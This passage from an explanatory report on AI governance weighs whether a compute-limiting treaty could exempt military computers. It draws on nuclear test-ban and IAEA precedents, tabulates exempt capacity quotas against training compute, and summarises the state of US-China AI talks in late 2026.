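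### Exempting military computers

The first agreement could reasonably leave out military computers. The world's classified machines probably have less than 2% of the capacity that forecasters expected OpenAI alone to have by the end of 2026. Inspecting them would be the most contentious part of the treaty and might prevent governments from signing it. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley notes that they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

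The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also shows the danger of an exemption. It allowed underground tests, and the United States went on to conduct most of its nuclear tests after 1963, all of them underground. Classified AI computing is small today, but the Pentagon and Amazon both have plans that could multiply it several times. An open-ended exemption for any computer that a government called military would deprive an AI treaty of most of its effect, because a state could classify a commercial data center and resume training there.

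As a compromise, each state could keep a fixed amount of computing that inspectors would not monitor. Under a similar IAEA rule, a country can ask to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent from safeguards. The agency assumes that a bomb takes about eight kilograms, so the exempt amount is too small to make one.

An AI quota would have to be too small for a prohibited training run. The table shows what different quotas would allow at 35% utilization.

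| Exempt capacity | Comparable to | Training compute in six months | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 H100e | Livermore's two small H100 clusters | 10²⁴ FLOP | The limit proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 2,700 H100e | EXA1-HE in France | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | More than the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 18,000 H100e | Slightly less than Mission | 10²⁶ FLOP | Most 2026 Claude models |
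| 47,000 H100e | Known classified machines at US weapons laboratories | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About half of Grok 4 |
| 95,000 H100e | Central estimate for all US classified computing | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 |

Under a strict treaty, a safe quota would be too small to be useful to a weapons laboratory. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the United States could exempt all the machines it is estimated to have, and a prohibited training run would still take almost a year on all of them together. That might give other states enough time to notice, although using the chips more efficiently could shorten the run to about four months.

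A quota would still require inspections, because somebody would have to confirm that the exempt machines were within it. The safest version would list each exempt machine and its number of chips, and would require a government to retire old capacity before adding more. The quota would also have to shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before, so a quota that was harmless at signing might not be harmless two years later.

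Negotiators would also have to decide whether every country gets the same quota. An equal quota large enough for El Capitan would let China build an unmonitored machine of the same size, while a quota based on existing computers would reward the United States for building first.

### Where US-China talks stood

The United States and China were discussing AI in late 2026 but had not publicly agreed to inspect each other's computers. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with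 AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to Voice of America.
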